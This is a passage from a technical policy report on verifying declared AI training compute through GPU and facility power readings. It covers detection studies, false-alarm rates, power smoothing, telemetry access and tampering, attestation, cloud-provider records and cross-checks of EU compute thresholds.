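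Inference follows customers' requests, which arrive at irregular times. Continuous batching changes the group of requests being processed at almost every step, and nothing keeps separate servers synchronized, so their power variations partly cancel when one meter covers many machines. If the power of each of 1,000 servers varies by 1 kilowatt, the total varies by 1,000 kilowatts when they vary together, but typically by only about 32 kilowatts when they vary independently, because independent variation grows with the square root of the number of servers. Uptime Institute's *Handling AI power fluctuations at the root cause* (2026) likewise reports that inference does not create the repeated, facility-wide swings that training does.

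A GPU training a model alone exchanges no data with other chips, so its power draw fluctuates much less. One A100 drew about 370 watts during training, and this varied by only a few watts in each cycle. A sensor on one chip has to detect other differences, such as the optimizer update at the end of each training step, when the chip adjusts the model's parameters. Inference has no such update. Memory speed probably limits the update, so the chip's current drops briefly.

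### Four tests from 2026

Four studies in 2026 tried to recognise training from readings of this kind. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) used what NVIDIA's chips report about themselves. *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance* (Gargiulo and Kulp, 2026) measured current with a probe clamped around the power cables of one H200. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulated readings from a meter for a whole facility. *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (Kimpson, 2026) recorded an H200's current for hours at a time and compared it with recordings of the work its operator had declared.

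| Study | Readings | Data | Main result | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | Nine GPU signals, once a second | 1,404 runs on nine GPU models | 98.2% of 30-second windows classified correctly | 3.06% of windows without training |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | Current, 10 million times a second | 1,610 five-second traces | About 97% of the 930 undisguised traces classified correctly | – |
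| Kimpson and colleagues | Simulated facility power, 20 times a second | 200 five-minute traces of each kind | At least 96% of training traces detected | 1% of traces, by design |
| Kimpson | Current, 200,000 times a second | 23.4 hours | All 188 training episodes detected on the test day | One in 8.8 hours |

The percentages are not comparable because each study addressed a different problem. Rahman and Tajdari built a classifier that learns from labelled examples. They recorded power, temperature, memory use, clock speeds and data transfer, and reduced each window of recordings to 166 statistics, such as averages and measures of repetition. The classifier then combines the results of a few hundred decision trees to determine whether the window shows training. How these measurements change over time matters because 35% of the 286 inference-like workloads they ran on an H100 had the same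 ratio of arithmetic to memory traffic as training. A classifier that used only that ratio would confuse those workloads with training.

Their classifier also worked on unfamiliar hardware. When they trained it on eight of nine GPU models and tested it on the ninth, it was more than 99% accurate whichever one they left out. Versions trained on a single consumer card did much worse, often scoring below 50% on data-centre chips. The largest machine in the tests had eight GPUs. The inference runs also did not include a service handling many users at once, which is the kind of inference a verifier would most often meet.

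Gargiulo and Kulp's classifier sorted traces into training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Always guessing the most common category would have been right 55% of the time. The classifier did not need the very fast probe, since its accuracy was still about 95% with 38,000 readings a second. However, the inference traces only cover a model reading prompts, not writing answers.

Kimpson later tried two of their published classifiers on his own recordings from the same kind of chip. One labelled every window of prompt processing as training, although prompt processing was the only kind of inference in its training data. The other made that mistake in only 2.4% of windows. Both had done well on the original data, so a verifier could not have known in advance which would fail.

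Accuracy also falls for some workloads that an operator deliberately disguises, in the worst cases to below half.

### Following the rhythm at a facility meter

Kimpson and colleagues looked only for the training cycle in power use. They used the power model from *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads*, in which computation fills 55 to 80% of each step and power drops by about 30% for the rest of the step. In their simulated data centre, one large job, either training or inference, accounted for 90% of the peak AI power, and eight small training and fine-tuning jobs shared the other 10%.

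The cycle of a real run speeds up and slows down as chips overheat or network links become congested. The program therefore divides five minutes of readings into 36 overlapping frames, measures how strongly the power oscillates at each frequency in each frame, and searches for the best path through them. A path's score is

V = (1 ÷ N) × [ Σ Lⱼ(kⱼ) − Σ |kⱼ − kⱼ₋₁| ]

where N is the number of frames and kⱼ is the frequency band the path occupies in frame j. Lⱼ is the natural logarithm of that band's strength divided by the median strength in the frame. The second sum charges the path one point for each band it moves between frames, so a path can follow a slow drift but gains little by jumping between unrelated peaks. The alarm threshold was about 0.91. A steady oscillation reaches that score if it is 2.5 times as strong as the median, and one simulated inference trace scored 0.73.

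This program detected every training trace when the cycle drifted by up to 0.4 hertz (cycles per second), and 96% at 1.5 hertz. A simpler test that looked for a fixed frequency found 98% of steady runs but only 59% of those that drifted by 0.1 hertz.

The meter has to take at least two readings a second and average over no more than half a second. Detection fell to 32% with one-second averaging, because each reading then covers a whole cycle of a one-second rhythm and successive readings are nearly the same. The H100's default power reading is a one-second average. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier probably worked with one reading a second because it also used eight other signals.

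All of these results come from simulations. Kimpson and colleagues took the training model's settings from published measurements, but they had to design the inference model themselves and have not compared it with a real service, so the inference results are weaker evidence. The program also searched only for cycles between 0.3 and 1.7 hertz, and Parshall's three jobs repeated at 0.06 to 0.1 hertz, well below that range. A verifier could search lower frequencies but would need longer frames.

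A regular rhythm in power use does not prove that a workload is training either. When the researchers simulated inference requests arriving in regular bursts and a power controller switching up and down, several versions of their detector labelled nearly all the traces as training.

### Comparing the current with declared work

Rahman and Tajdari, Gargiulo and Kulp, and Kimpson and colleagues all ask whether a reading looks like training. Kimpson and colleagues also ask whether it matches what the operator declared. This second comparison comes from Scher and Thiergart's report on verifying AI agreements. The verifier records the permitted work on the operator's own chips, then investigates anything that departs from those recordings. This method needs no examples of prohibited work and does not depend on a classifier trained on one set of machines working on another.

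Kimpson declared three activities for a small language model: reading prompts, writing answers and sitting idle. His program repeatedly splits the recordings of declared work at random. It gives a high score to any five-second window that the splits isolate quickly, because such a window is unlike the rest. The program uses a separate set of recordings to set the alarm threshold at the score that 95% of declared windows stay below, and it raises an alarm when three of five successive windows score above that threshold.

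On the test day, the GPU mostly ran inference or sat idle, with 188 scored training episodes mixed into the inference. Each lasted between five seconds and four minutes. The program detected all of them, typically within three seconds of the first training step. It raised one false alarm, while the GPU was idle.

The margin was thin, though, with declared windows scoring between 0.39 and 0.68 and training windows between 0.66 and 0.71. A classifier that Kimpson trained also found all 188 episodes, but it had the unusual advantage of learning from the same GPU it later monitored.

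The accuracy of the comparison depends on the reference recordings. When Kimpson used only recordings of answers being written, the alarm was on for 99.97% of the time the chip was idle, which is at least an obvious failure. He then added idle recordings to the set that fixes the threshold, but not to the set that teaches the program what declared work looks like. The idle windows scored as highly unusual and pushed the threshold so high that the program missed all 188 episodes. It also gave no false alarms that might have revealed the problem.

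An operator can also corrupt the reference unnoticed by training a model while the verifier is recording, because the program then learns to accept training as declared work. The verifier therefore has to supervise the recording, and should later run some known training to check that the alarm still works. In Kimpson's tests, the working version flagged all such training, while the version with the misplaced idle recordings flagged only 0.17% of it. Passing this check does not guarantee a sound reference, however, because in another test with a contaminated reference, the program still recognised obvious training but missed a less obvious run.

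References also go out of date. A reference built from ten five-second windows, spread over about four minutes of a single run, flagged 11% of the remaining windows from that run and 29% of windows from the same work on other days. Recording over several days helped, but nobody has measured how much recording would be needed for a commercial operator, which serves many models under changing loads and often updates its software.

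An alarm from this method indicates undeclared work, which may not be training. The alarm was on almost continuously when Kimpson ran undeclared test programs unrelated to AI models, such as one that only multiplied large matrices. These alarms would be correct under an agreement that required operators to declare everything, but an inspector would still have to find out what had run.

### False alarms across 10,000 GPUs

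A 3% false-alarm rate sounds low, but most chips in an inference cluster are not training anything, so even a small error rate can produce more false alarms than true ones. Suppose a cluster has 10,000 GPUs, of which 100 are training. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier flagged 98.9% of training windows and 3.06% of the others. At those rates, one 30-second window would give these results:

| | GPUs | Flagged | Not flagged |
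|---|---|---|---|
| Training | 100 | 99 | 1 |
| Inference | 9,900 | 303 | 9,597 |

The classifier labels 97% of the chips correctly, but three quarters of the chips it flags as training are not training. If no chips were training, it would still flag about 306 every 30 seconds, or about 880,000 false alarms a day.

No inspector would act on a single flagged window. If errors were independent, requiring flags in six of ten successive windows would reduce false alarms to about one every two days for the whole cluster. But errors are unlikely to be independent, because an inference service that resembles training in one window will probably resemble it in the next. In the worst case, the same 300 chips would be flagged all day, and checking more windows would not help. The verifier would have to inspect those chips once to find out what they were running, then add that workload to the classifier's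 examples.

The size of frontier training runs makes the problem easier. A run on 1,000 of the 10,000 chips would raise the number flagged from about 306 to about 1,260, while independent errors would change it by only about 17 from one window to the next. A verifier could look for that jump and ignore individual chips. It would still have to allow for changes that affect many chips at once, such as a new version of the inference software.

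Kimpson's apparently better result, one false alarm in 8.8 hours, would still mean about 1,100 an hour across 10,000 similar chips. The chip was also idle for 8.35 of the 8.8 hours and generated answers for only 28 minutes. The program raised no false alarms in those 28 minutes, but a true rate as high as six an hour could produce none in so short a time.

A facility meter avoids multiplying errors by the number of chips. A 1% false-alarm rate per five-minute window still means about three a day at each site, so Kimpson and colleagues combined the windows. For each one they calculated p, the share of simulated inference windows with a score at least as high, and converted it to

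e = 1 ÷ (2√p)

An ordinary window with p = 0.5 gets a value of 0.71, and a suspicious one with p = 0.01 gets a value of 5. The program multiplies these values over the day and raises an alarm when the product passes 1,000. Five suspicious windows in a row are enough to raise the alarm, while ordinary windows lower the product. The alarm went off on only three of 2,000 simulated days without a large training run.

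Real buildings are less predictable than simulated ones. Parshall added logged training power to recordings from electricity meters on a university campus and set the detector to allow about one false alarm a day, or 14 in the two-week test. Most tests produced close to 14, but a few produced around 100 or more, and one produced 178, because the campus's ordinary load had changed since the week used to set the threshold. A data centre's load may be steadier than a campus's, but a verifier would have to show this at each site.

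### Reinforcement learning

Reinforcement learning blurs the distinction between training and inference that all these methods depend on. A language model attempts a task many times. A program or another model scores the attempts, and the developer's software updates the model to make successful ones more likely. Generating the attempts is inference and often takes most of the time. Only the updates look like conventional training, and some developers run them on separate GPUs.

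Suppose a reinforcement-learning job spends 80% of its GPU-hours generating attempts. A perfect classifier would label those hours as inference, so a verifier who counted only the hours labelled as training would miss them. California's compute threshold includes reinforcement learning, so the verifier would be wrong to exclude those hours, even though the classifier had labelled the physical activity correctly.

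None of the four studies tested such a job. The nearest evidence comes from Kimpson and colleagues, who excluded training without a shared step from their main tests but simulated one such run as a control. Their detectors caught between 47% and 100% of its traces, depending on the decision rule.

Comparison with declared jobs could work somewhat better, since an operator could declare a reinforcement-learning job and let the verifier record it. But a model that writes answers for its own training does much the same calculations as one that writes them for customers. To tell the two apart, the verifier would need to use network traffic or the operator's logs to find out where the answers went.

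### Smoothing for the grid

Operators already have a reason unrelated to verification to remove the training rhythm. Choukse and colleagues at Microsoft, OpenAI and NVIDIA warn that the power swings of a large run could set off damaging vibrations in power-station turbines or oscillations along transmission lines. A utility may therefore limit how strongly a data centre's power oscillates, for example between 0.1 and 20 hertz, a range that includes the one-second training cycle. *Source Side Mitigation of AI Datacenter Power Fluctuations* (2026) points to similar limits in the requirements for connecting large sites to the grid.

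There are several ways to meet such limits. *Provisioning to Runtime Optimization of a 100 MW-Scale AI Cluster* (2026) describes software that keeps a GPU busy with meaningless arithmetic whenever its real work pauses. On a large training cluster, the software removed the pulses and slowed training by less than 3%. NVIDIA's GB200 chips have a built-in minimum power level and built-in limits on how fast power can rise. *EasyRider* (2026) proposes giving each rack a power supply that spreads sudden changes in power over 30 seconds or more, without changing the software.

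A flat power reading is therefore poor evidence that a site is not training. How much information the verifier loses depends on where the smoothing happens. A battery or special power supply in the rack hides training's power swings from the facility's meter but leaves the chips' current unchanged. Kimpson and colleagues suggest placing a meter between the storage and the chips, or on the storage itself, which has to charge and discharge in time with the training.

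Filler arithmetic changes the chip's own power draw, so a probe on its cables would also measure the smoothed load. It also makes it harder to count operations from energy use, because the chip spends some electricity on calculations that don't contribute to training. Parshall estimates that holding power at its high level during the 16-GPU fine-tuning run would increase the GPUs' energy use by about 11%.

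An operator that declares only inference has little need for such smoothing, so finding it in use might justify a closer look. But it would be weak evidence of training, since the equipment may be standard or left over from an earlier training run. It would be better for operators to declare their smoothing settings along with their workloads, and for the verifier to make its reference recordings with the same settings.

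## Who can see the readings and who can trust them

A verifier has to get power readings to compare a cluster's power use with its declared work. The operator usually has the most complete readings, but it also made the declaration that the verifier is trying to check.

### What each party can observe

| Party | What it can usually read | What it usually cannot read |
|---|---|---|
| Tenant in a virtual machine | GPU power, often for the whole chip | Processor energy, neighbours' activity, cooling |
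| Tenant with a whole server | RAPL and NVML | Rack meters, cooling |
| Customer of a hosted model | Token counts and response times | Any power reading |
| Cloud provider | Billing records, server controllers, rack and facility meters | Tenants' code and, on some products, their RAPL and NVML readings |
| Developer with its own data centre | Every meter, log and job schedule on the site | – |
| Domestic regulator | Documents it requests | Live readings |
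| Foreign inspector | Whatever an agreement allows, plus heat and building size from outside | Anything else inside the site |

A tenant with one partition of a GPU can read power and temperature for the whole GPU. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) points out that NVIDIA's tools take these readings directly from the physical sensors, which MIG does not divide, and that reading them requires no administrator rights. The power reading therefore includes the neighbours' use, and the tenant cannot tell how much of it is its own.

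On some products, such as bare-metal servers, the provider can read less than its customer and may have to rely on a rack meter.

A regulator normally works from documents. The EU's AI Office can request a developer's compute and energy figures. To check them directly, the authority or a trusted third party would need access to the hardware, according to *Training Compute Thresholds*, the study for the Joint Research Centre. A foreign inspector may not even be able to request documents. Infrared imaging can detect a data centre's heat from outside, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026). This might expose an undeclared site, but it would show little about what ran there.

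### Why RAPL access became restricted

Until 2020, any user logged in to a typical Linux machine could read RAPL's energy counters. That year, researchers published PLATYPUS, an attack that used the counters to steal secrets from other programs. It worked because a processor's energy use depends slightly on the data it is handling. *Application-Specific Power Side-Channel Attacks and Countermeasures* (2025), a survey, explains that the attackers used statistical analysis of small variations in the readings to distinguish between instructions and between data with different numbers of 1s. With enough readings, they recovered encryption keys without physical access to the machine.

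Intel rated the problem as medium severity in *2020.2 IPU* (2020), its security advisory of 10 November, and released two fixes, which it describes in *Running Average Power Limit Energy Reporting*. The first fix, in Linux from version 5.10, lets only the system administrator read the counters. This does not protect an SGX enclave, a sealed area of memory that is meant to keep data secret even from the administrator. The second fix therefore makes the processor add random noise to its readings on machines with enclaves switched on. A program might use 169 joules with one piece of data and 171 with another, but with the noise the counter might show anything from 165 to 185 joules in either case.

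The noise makes short measurements less reliable. Filtered power readings typically differ from unfiltered ones by less than 2% over one-second intervals, but by 5 to 15% over 100 milliseconds. A tool that divides a processor's energy every ten seconds should lose little accuracy. With Intel's original filter, readings could be off by up to 50% even over one second.

A cloud provider can use its hypervisor to block guests from reading RAPL, but not all providers have done so. *DeepTheft* (2023) reports that software containers could still read the counters after the Linux fix, and that some Amazon cloud machines also allowed access. Providers can change these settings, so a tenant should test its own machine before relying on a tool that needs RAPL.

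Blocking the counters only partly removes the leak. The survey also describes an attack that measures time instead of energy. A processor slows down when it reaches its power limit, so a program's running time can reveal something about the power it draws.

### Accuracy and integrity

A reading is accurate if it is close to the true power, and it has integrity if nobody has changed it before it reaches the verifier. A sensor accurate to within 5% gives no protection against an operator who multiplies every reading by two thirds before handing over the log.

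A GPU's power reading passes from the sensor through the chip's firmware, the driver and a monitoring program to a log file. The operator controls at least the last three, so it could scale the readings, delete some hours, replay an earlier month or swap one chip's readings for another's. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Monfared, Ganji and colleagues, 2026) reports that someone with full control of the host computer can reset, forge or suppress the chip's counters. Even the H100 has no sealed log that would reveal such tampering.

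Comparing the log with a meter that the operator doesn't control can expose crude tampering. The electricity company's meter is an obvious choice because the company has its own reasons to count every kilowatt-hour, but that meter covers the whole site. Suppose 10,000 H100s draw 6 megawatts, the rest of their servers draws 3, and cooling and power conversion add 20%, for a total of 10.8 megawatts. If the operator lowers the logged GPU readings by a third, to 4 megawatts, the servers appear to draw 7 megawatts and the site's PUE appears to be 1.54 instead of 1.2. That is high for a new data centre but below the 2020 industry average of 1.58, so the totals alone would not prove tampering, though a separate meter on the cooling equipment would.

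### Signed readings and tamper-resistant chips

Attestation could protect a reading after it leaves the chip. The manufacturer builds a secret key into each chip and gives verifiers a matching public key. An attested energy reading would work roughly as follows.

1. The verifier sends the chip a random number.
2. The chip uses its secret key to sign that number, its energy counter and a fingerprint of the firmware it is running.
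3. The verifier checks the signature with the public key and compares the fingerprint with that of approved firmware.

The operator could not alter the figure without invalidating the signature. It could not reuse an old answer either, because the random number would be wrong.

Chips with attestation already exist, including NVIDIA's. Monfared and colleagues explain that attestation covers where a workload came from and how well it is isolated, but not how much of the chip it used. Kimpson and colleagues write that attested monitoring firmware does not yet exist.

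Attestation also depends on the chip's key staying secret from whoever holds the chip. Researchers have repeatedly broken comparable protections on Intel and AMD processors, and NVIDIA's confidential-computing mode is not meant to withstand advanced physical attacks. That limit is reasonable for customers mainly worried about remote hackers, but in verification the operator who might cheat has the chip in its own building.

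A signature does not protect the sensor either. GPU boards measure current from the voltage across a small resistor, so soldering an identical resistor in parallel with it would halve both the voltage and the reading. The chip would then sign a reading of 300 watts when the board was drawing 600. The operator would have to modify thousands of boards to hide much computation, and an inspector could discover this by opening a few of them.

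Counting operations on the chip would remove the need to convert energy readings into operations. Ansari compares three designs. The cheapest would adapt the performance counters that H100s already have, but these are the easiest to manipulate because NVIDIA designed them for debugging. The second would put a separate processor in a sealed enclosure to monitor everything that enters or leaves the AI chip. The third would spread about 10,000 small security circuits across the chip, and each would use up a licensed allowance as the chip worked. Each circuit would have fewer than 40,000 transistors, so together they would add no more than half a percent to the H100's 80 billion.

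None of these designs is ready. Ansari cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread. If work began at the end of 2026, the chips would be widespread sometime between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, also regard protection against physical tampering as an open problem, especially if the attacker is a state. Ansari argues that the hardware need not be tamper-proof. It may be enough that an inspector can tell if someone has interfered with it, as with the seals that nuclear inspectors use.

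Monfared and colleagues propose an approach that doesn't rely on the chip's own readings. The verifier sends the GPU a calculation, such as multiplying two random matrices, and times the answer. If an idle chip takes two seconds and this one takes three, another job is probably running on it. However, these calculations use electricity and interrupt paying work, and a slow answer doesn't show what the other job is. Kimpson and colleagues object that the calculations run on the operator's untrusted hardware. For example, an operator might use an idle chip of the same model to answer for a busy one.

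### A meter that the verifier owns

An external meter does not rely on the operator's chips or software. The verifier would attach it to the power feed, seal it, and send the readings to its own recorder. Kimpson and colleagues note that such meters could be added to existing data centres, so a verifier would not have to wait for new chips. Ansari rates facility-level power monitoring as deployable now, but only for coarse detection.

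A meter on the building's supply is easy to guard but measures all tenants together. A rack meter can isolate a training run that fills whole racks, but installing hundreds of them requires much more access. No external meter can separate customers' use of a GPU that serves thousands of them at once, so the verifier would again need the operator's activity logs, with the same doubts about their integrity. A trusted meter is therefore much more useful for dedicated training than for dividing up shared inference.

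The verifier also has to make sure the meter covers all the power. An operator could power the rack through a second cable, or from generators and batteries that the meter doesn't measure. Even if the total is right, the operator controls the number formats, data, clock speeds and idle states that determine how many operations the energy represents.

### Cloud providers as record keepers

When a developer rents its hardware, the cloud provider already has records of how much it used. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argues that governments should use cloud providers as intermediaries, much as they use banks to detect money laundering. Providers would verify the identity of very large customers, keep records of their use and check their declarations, mostly with data that already exists, and would cut off those who broke the rules where the law required it.

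| Record | Do providers collect it? | Can a customer distort it? |
|---|---|---|
| Chips rented and hours used | Yes, for billing | Hardly at all |
| Cluster power and network traffic | Yes, for maintenance | By changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Utilisation of each chip | Some do | By changing the workload, probably at a cost in speed |
| Code and training data | No | – |

Billing records are the most reliable of these, and they can be used to calculate the maximum possible computation without any power data. A customer who rented 3,000 H100s for 30 days could have performed at most 7.7 × 10^24 operations at the chips' 16-bit peak speed, which is below the European threshold. At the 8-bit peak, the limit would be 1.5 × 10^25, so the provider would need other evidence to rule out a run above the threshold. Power and utilisation records could help by showing whether the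 chips were busy the whole time.

The arrangement depends on the provider being independent of its customer. Google trains models in its own data centres, and in 2024 OpenAI had close financial ties with Microsoft, and Anthropic with Amazon. If a provider and its customer both profit from the same model, both may benefit from a false report. For such cases, Heim and colleagues suggest whistleblower schemes, extra outside scrutiny and direct inspections. When a developer owns the whole data centre, the provider's records are the developer's own, so an outside meter becomes more useful.

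Developers could also split a run among several providers. Heim and colleagues reply that each new generation of models has needed about ten times as much compute as the last. If the threshold is set just above the compute used for current models, a developer training the next generation would need more than ten providers to keep every part below it. This argument does not apply to runs only slightly above the threshold, since two providers are enough to hide a run of 1.6 × 10^25 operations from a rule set at 10^25.

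Providers could catch some split runs by looking at the rate of use as well as the total. A customer with enough chips to pass the threshold within a few months might deserve attention even if it leaves after a few weeks. Providers could also pool their records of large customers, but competition law may restrict this, and they would have to recognise the same customer under different company names.

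Enforcement is also difficult across borders. *Training Compute Thresholds* reports that around 75% of data centres are outside Europe, so the EU would have to enforce its law abroad or rely on other governments. As an alternative, the study suggests that developers voluntarily ask their providers for usage data and submit it as proof of compliance. This would help honest developers support their figures, but would not catch dishonest ones who choose not to ask. Because strict rules in one country may also drive customers to another, Heim and colleagues want an international body for compute oversight, similar to the Financial Action Task Force, which coordinates rules against money laundering.

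### What power traces reveal about a model

More detailed readings can reveal trade secrets. Chaudhuri and colleagues recorded a GPU's power about seven times a second while it ran transformers, the type of model behind most chatbots. On a laptop GPU, power rose in steps as a small translation model generated each word, and models with more layers produced more steps. The researchers then trained a classifier on two-minute recordings of power and temperature from an A40, a data-centre GPU. It identified a language model's family 95% of the time and a vision model's 91% of the time.

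The classifier only had to choose among a few public models, eight of each kind, so its results don't show that a power trace would reveal the design of an unfamiliar model. Chaudhuri and colleagues warn that one tenant could spy on another across MIG partitions, but their tests didn't cover that case because the A40 doesn't support MIG.

Stealing a model's parameters this way is much harder. Qaiss, Horvath and colleagues (2026), in *ML Models Are Not Ciphers*, simulated an attacker with perfect, noise-free measurements of how the chip's stored values changed during the calculation. The attacker needed fewer than ten traces to recover an encryption key, but 5,000 to copy an eight-layer image-recognition model and 20,000 to copy one with 11 layers. Even 200,000 were not enough for a 21-layer model. With realistic noise, recovering the first layer alone took more than ten million traces. These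 models are tiny compared with a frontier language model, and a rack meter's readings would be far too coarse for the attack, so parameter theft is a weak objection to metering a rack.

Leaks of commercial information are a more realistic concern. A few months of rack readings could reveal when a developer started a large training run, how often it was interrupted and roughly how many chips it used. Competitors would value this information, and a foreign inspector's government might too. Heim and colleagues warn that states would have strong incentives to misuse any access they gained through an oversight scheme.

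### Coarser readings and on-site processing

How much detail a verifier needs depends on what it is checking. To estimate the operations in a month-long run, it could use one energy total per day, which would contain none of the rapid changes that help identify a model. To tell training from inference at a facility meter, it would need at least two readings a second, judging by the simulations in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*. That is not much slower than the seven a second that Chaudhuri and colleagues used, although their readings came from a single chip. A facility meter would blend many unrelated jobs together, but it might obscure a large synchronised run much less.

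Another option is to add random noise. As with Intel's filter, the noise can hide small, rapid differences but would mostly cancel out over longer periods, so a monthly total would still be usable.

If the verifier needs detailed readings, a sealed computer could process them on site. Both sides would inspect its program beforehand, and it would report only the total energy and whether the trace matched the declared work. The verifier would need to be confident that the operator had not altered the computer, and the operator would need to be confident that the computer was not sending out anything else. O'Gara and colleagues also list preventing such leaks as an unsolved problem in hardware-based verification. Both sides would need to agree in advance on who could examine the raw readings after an alarm.

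Sampling could reduce how much the verifier has to see. Suppose a site has 300 racks, each with a sealed recorder, and an undeclared job ran on 15 of them. An inspector who later opened 30 recorders at random would have about an 80% chance of including at least one of those 15, and the traces from the other 270 would stay private. The operator could not keep the job off the chosen racks, because the inspector would choose them only after the job was over.

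Some ways of protecting customers' secrets make attribution harder. When Chaudhuri and colleagues reported their attack, NVIDIA replied that telemetry should be disabled for sensitive uses such as confidential computing and MIG. This would stop tenants on a shared chip from using it to spy on one another, but it would remove the only power reading most of them have. A dedicated training cluster has no other tenants to guard against, so this is a weaker reason for a developer to switch telemetry off there.

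## Checking a reported figure

Suppose a developer reports that it trained a model with 6 × 10^25 operations on 20,000 H100s over 90 days, and that the servers used 43 gigawatt-hours (GWh) of electricity. A verifier can use the energy figure to check the number of operations only if four premises hold:

1. The meters cover all the hardware that the developer used for the model.
2. The energy belongs to the reported workload.
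3. The energy converts into operations within a known factor.
4. The rule counts the same operations that used the energy.

The verifier's estimate will be too low if the meters miss some of the run's hardware, and too high if they record other work. These errors can cancel out. If the meters missed a fifth of the run's energy use, but a fifth of the energy they recorded went to other jobs, the total would be correct by accident. The verifier therefore has to check separately that the meters cover all the run's hardware and that they record only the run, even when the final numbers agree.

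### The premises in three cases

| Premise | Run in a dedicated cluster | Run split among providers | Inference on shared machines |
|---|---|---|---|
| The meters cover all the hardware | An inspector can check this on site | Fails if one provider's records are missing | Needs a list of every machine that served the model |
| The energy belongs to the workload | Needs the job schedule | Needs every provider's job schedule | Needs a rule for dividing shared machines |
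| The conversion factor is known | Best after calibration on the cluster | Needs calibration at each site | Changes with the load |
| The rule counts the same operations | Depends on the legal definition | Someone must also add up the stages | Mostly fails for a rule on training |

The second premise can fail even in a cluster dedicated to one tenant, because developers also run experiments there that they later abandon. *Training Compute Thresholds*, the study for the EU's Joint Research Centre, recommends leaving these experiments out of a model's total. If they made up a tenth of the cluster's operations, an estimate for the whole cluster would be 11% too high for the model.

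When a run is split among providers, missing records matter much more than inaccurate ones. Suppose a developer divides 2.4 × 10^25 operations equally among three providers, and a verifier estimates each provider's operations from its energy use, with an independent error of 12%. The error in the total would be only about 7%. But if the verifier knew of only two providers, its estimate would be about a third too low.

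Different providers may also handle different stages of the work, with one hosting the original training and another a large round of further training a year later. The study recommends that a developer notify the regulator once the sum of the two is reasonably certain to pass the threshold. Neither provider would know the total, so the developer would have to name both. Providers could at least help to show which of their jobs were training. Ansari cites classifiers that used power, network traffic and chip activity to recognise AI training with 95% accuracy across ten types of model.

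The operator of an inference service has to identify every machine that served the model, as Google did for its Gemini estimate. If a GPU runs several programs in different number formats, *Training Compute Thresholds* recommends assuming the smallest format. This is cautious, but assuming 8-bit instead of 16-bit numbers doubles the estimate. Energy per token can also vary about threefold with the load.

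The fourth premise is the weakest for inference. *Training Compute Thresholds* treats the extra computation customers use to get better answers as outside the scope of a training threshold. Measuring a service's energy therefore mainly helps explain what the machines were doing when they weren't training.

### Which operations the rule counts

Even for training, whether the fourth premise holds depends on whose definition is used. The European Commission's total includes pre-training (the main round of training), synthetic data generation and fine-tuning, according to PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines*. The Joint Research Centre's study proposed a narrower definition, which would count computation that updates the final model's parameters or creates training material specific to the model's current state. It would leave out the generation of synthetic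 data that other developers could reuse.

The study illustrates this with AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself. Choosing each move took about 5.4 × 10^13 operations, and training on that move took about 10^11. Counting only the training steps would miss more than 99% of the operations, although a power meter would record the energy used for all of them. The study's method would include the self-play because the games depended on what the program had learned so far.

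Compute that developers may leave out of a declaration matters more now than when the EU drafted its law. Pre-training then made up 90 to 99% of a model's training compute, according to Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies*. Developers now rely much more on synthetic data, reward models and training for reasoning, and regulations often don't count the compute these use. *Training Compute Thresholds* also proposes letting developers skip detailed tracking of methods that together use less than 20% of the total. If a developer left out almost 20%, a perfect energy-based estimate would be almost 25% above its declaration, even though the developer had complied.

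### Comparing several estimates of one run

*Training Compute Thresholds* proposes a cross-check that does not require access to the hardware. The regulator estimates the same training run in several ways and looks for large differences. For the 20,000-GPU run, the estimates might look like this:

| Estimate | Inputs | Operations |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware-based | 20,000 chips, 90 days, 40% of peak speed | 6.2 × 10^25 |
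| Parameter-based | 500 billion parameters, 20 trillion tokens | 6.0 × 10^25 |
| Energy-based | 43 GWh, 1 kilowatt per GPU, 40% of peak speed | 6.1 × 10^25 |

The energy-based estimate starts with how long the chips ran. The eight-GPU server at Brookhaven drew about 1 kilowatt per GPU while training a language model. At that rate, 43 GWh corresponds to about 43 million GPU-hours. Multiplying the GPU-hours by each chip's actual speed gives the number of operations.

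That speed is an assumption. The study puts typical utilisation in language-model training at 20 to 60%, which would give 3.1 × 10^25 to 9.2 × 10^25 operations for the same energy. The hardware-based estimate depends on the same assumption, so agreement between the two confirms the GPU-hours but is only weak evidence of how much work the chips did in that time. The parameter-based estimate is a more useful comparison because it does not depend on utilisation.

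Even honest estimates can differ: in the study, hardware-based and parameter-based figures differed by a factor of 1.4 on average across 23 models with enough published detail. Earlier research put the maximum difference at about a factor of two. The simple parameter formula usually contributes little to the gap. For Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, it gives 3.8 × 10^25 operations, and a more detailed calculation gives about 6% more.

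The study recommends that developers report both estimates and that regulators use their geometric mean, which is the square root of their product. If the estimates differ by a factor of 1.4, the mean is within about 18% of each. The study also recommends that regulators treat it as evidence of non-compliance if the estimates differ by more than a factor of ten.

### What under-reporting the comparison would catch

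A tenfold gap is a very loose test near a legal threshold. Suppose a developer reports 9 × 10^24 operations, just below the European line, and its hardware records are accurate:

| Operations implied by hardware records | Gap | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 1.5 × 10^25 | 1.7 | Within the range of honest estimates |
| 6 × 10^25 | 6.7 | Outside that range, but below the tenfold test |
| 1.2 × 10^26 | 13 | Evidence of non-compliance |

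The tenfold test alone would miss a run that was nine times over the European threshold. A regulator should start asking questions at a much smaller gap, about twofold. The study suggests that the regulator could then request the inputs behind each estimate.

If the developer in the middle row had performed only 9 × 10^24 operations in 43 million GPU-hours, its chips would have averaged about 6% of their peak speed. That is well below the typical range, but it wouldn't prove that the report was false, since NVIDIA's review of its own training jobs found an average of only 13.6% for those on 5,888 GPUs.

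The comparison is better at finding mistakes than fraud. The developer supplies the chip-hours, the number of parameters and often the energy figure, so if it falsified them consistently, the comparison would show no gap. *Training Compute Thresholds* acknowledges that its method cannot detect fraudulent reporting.

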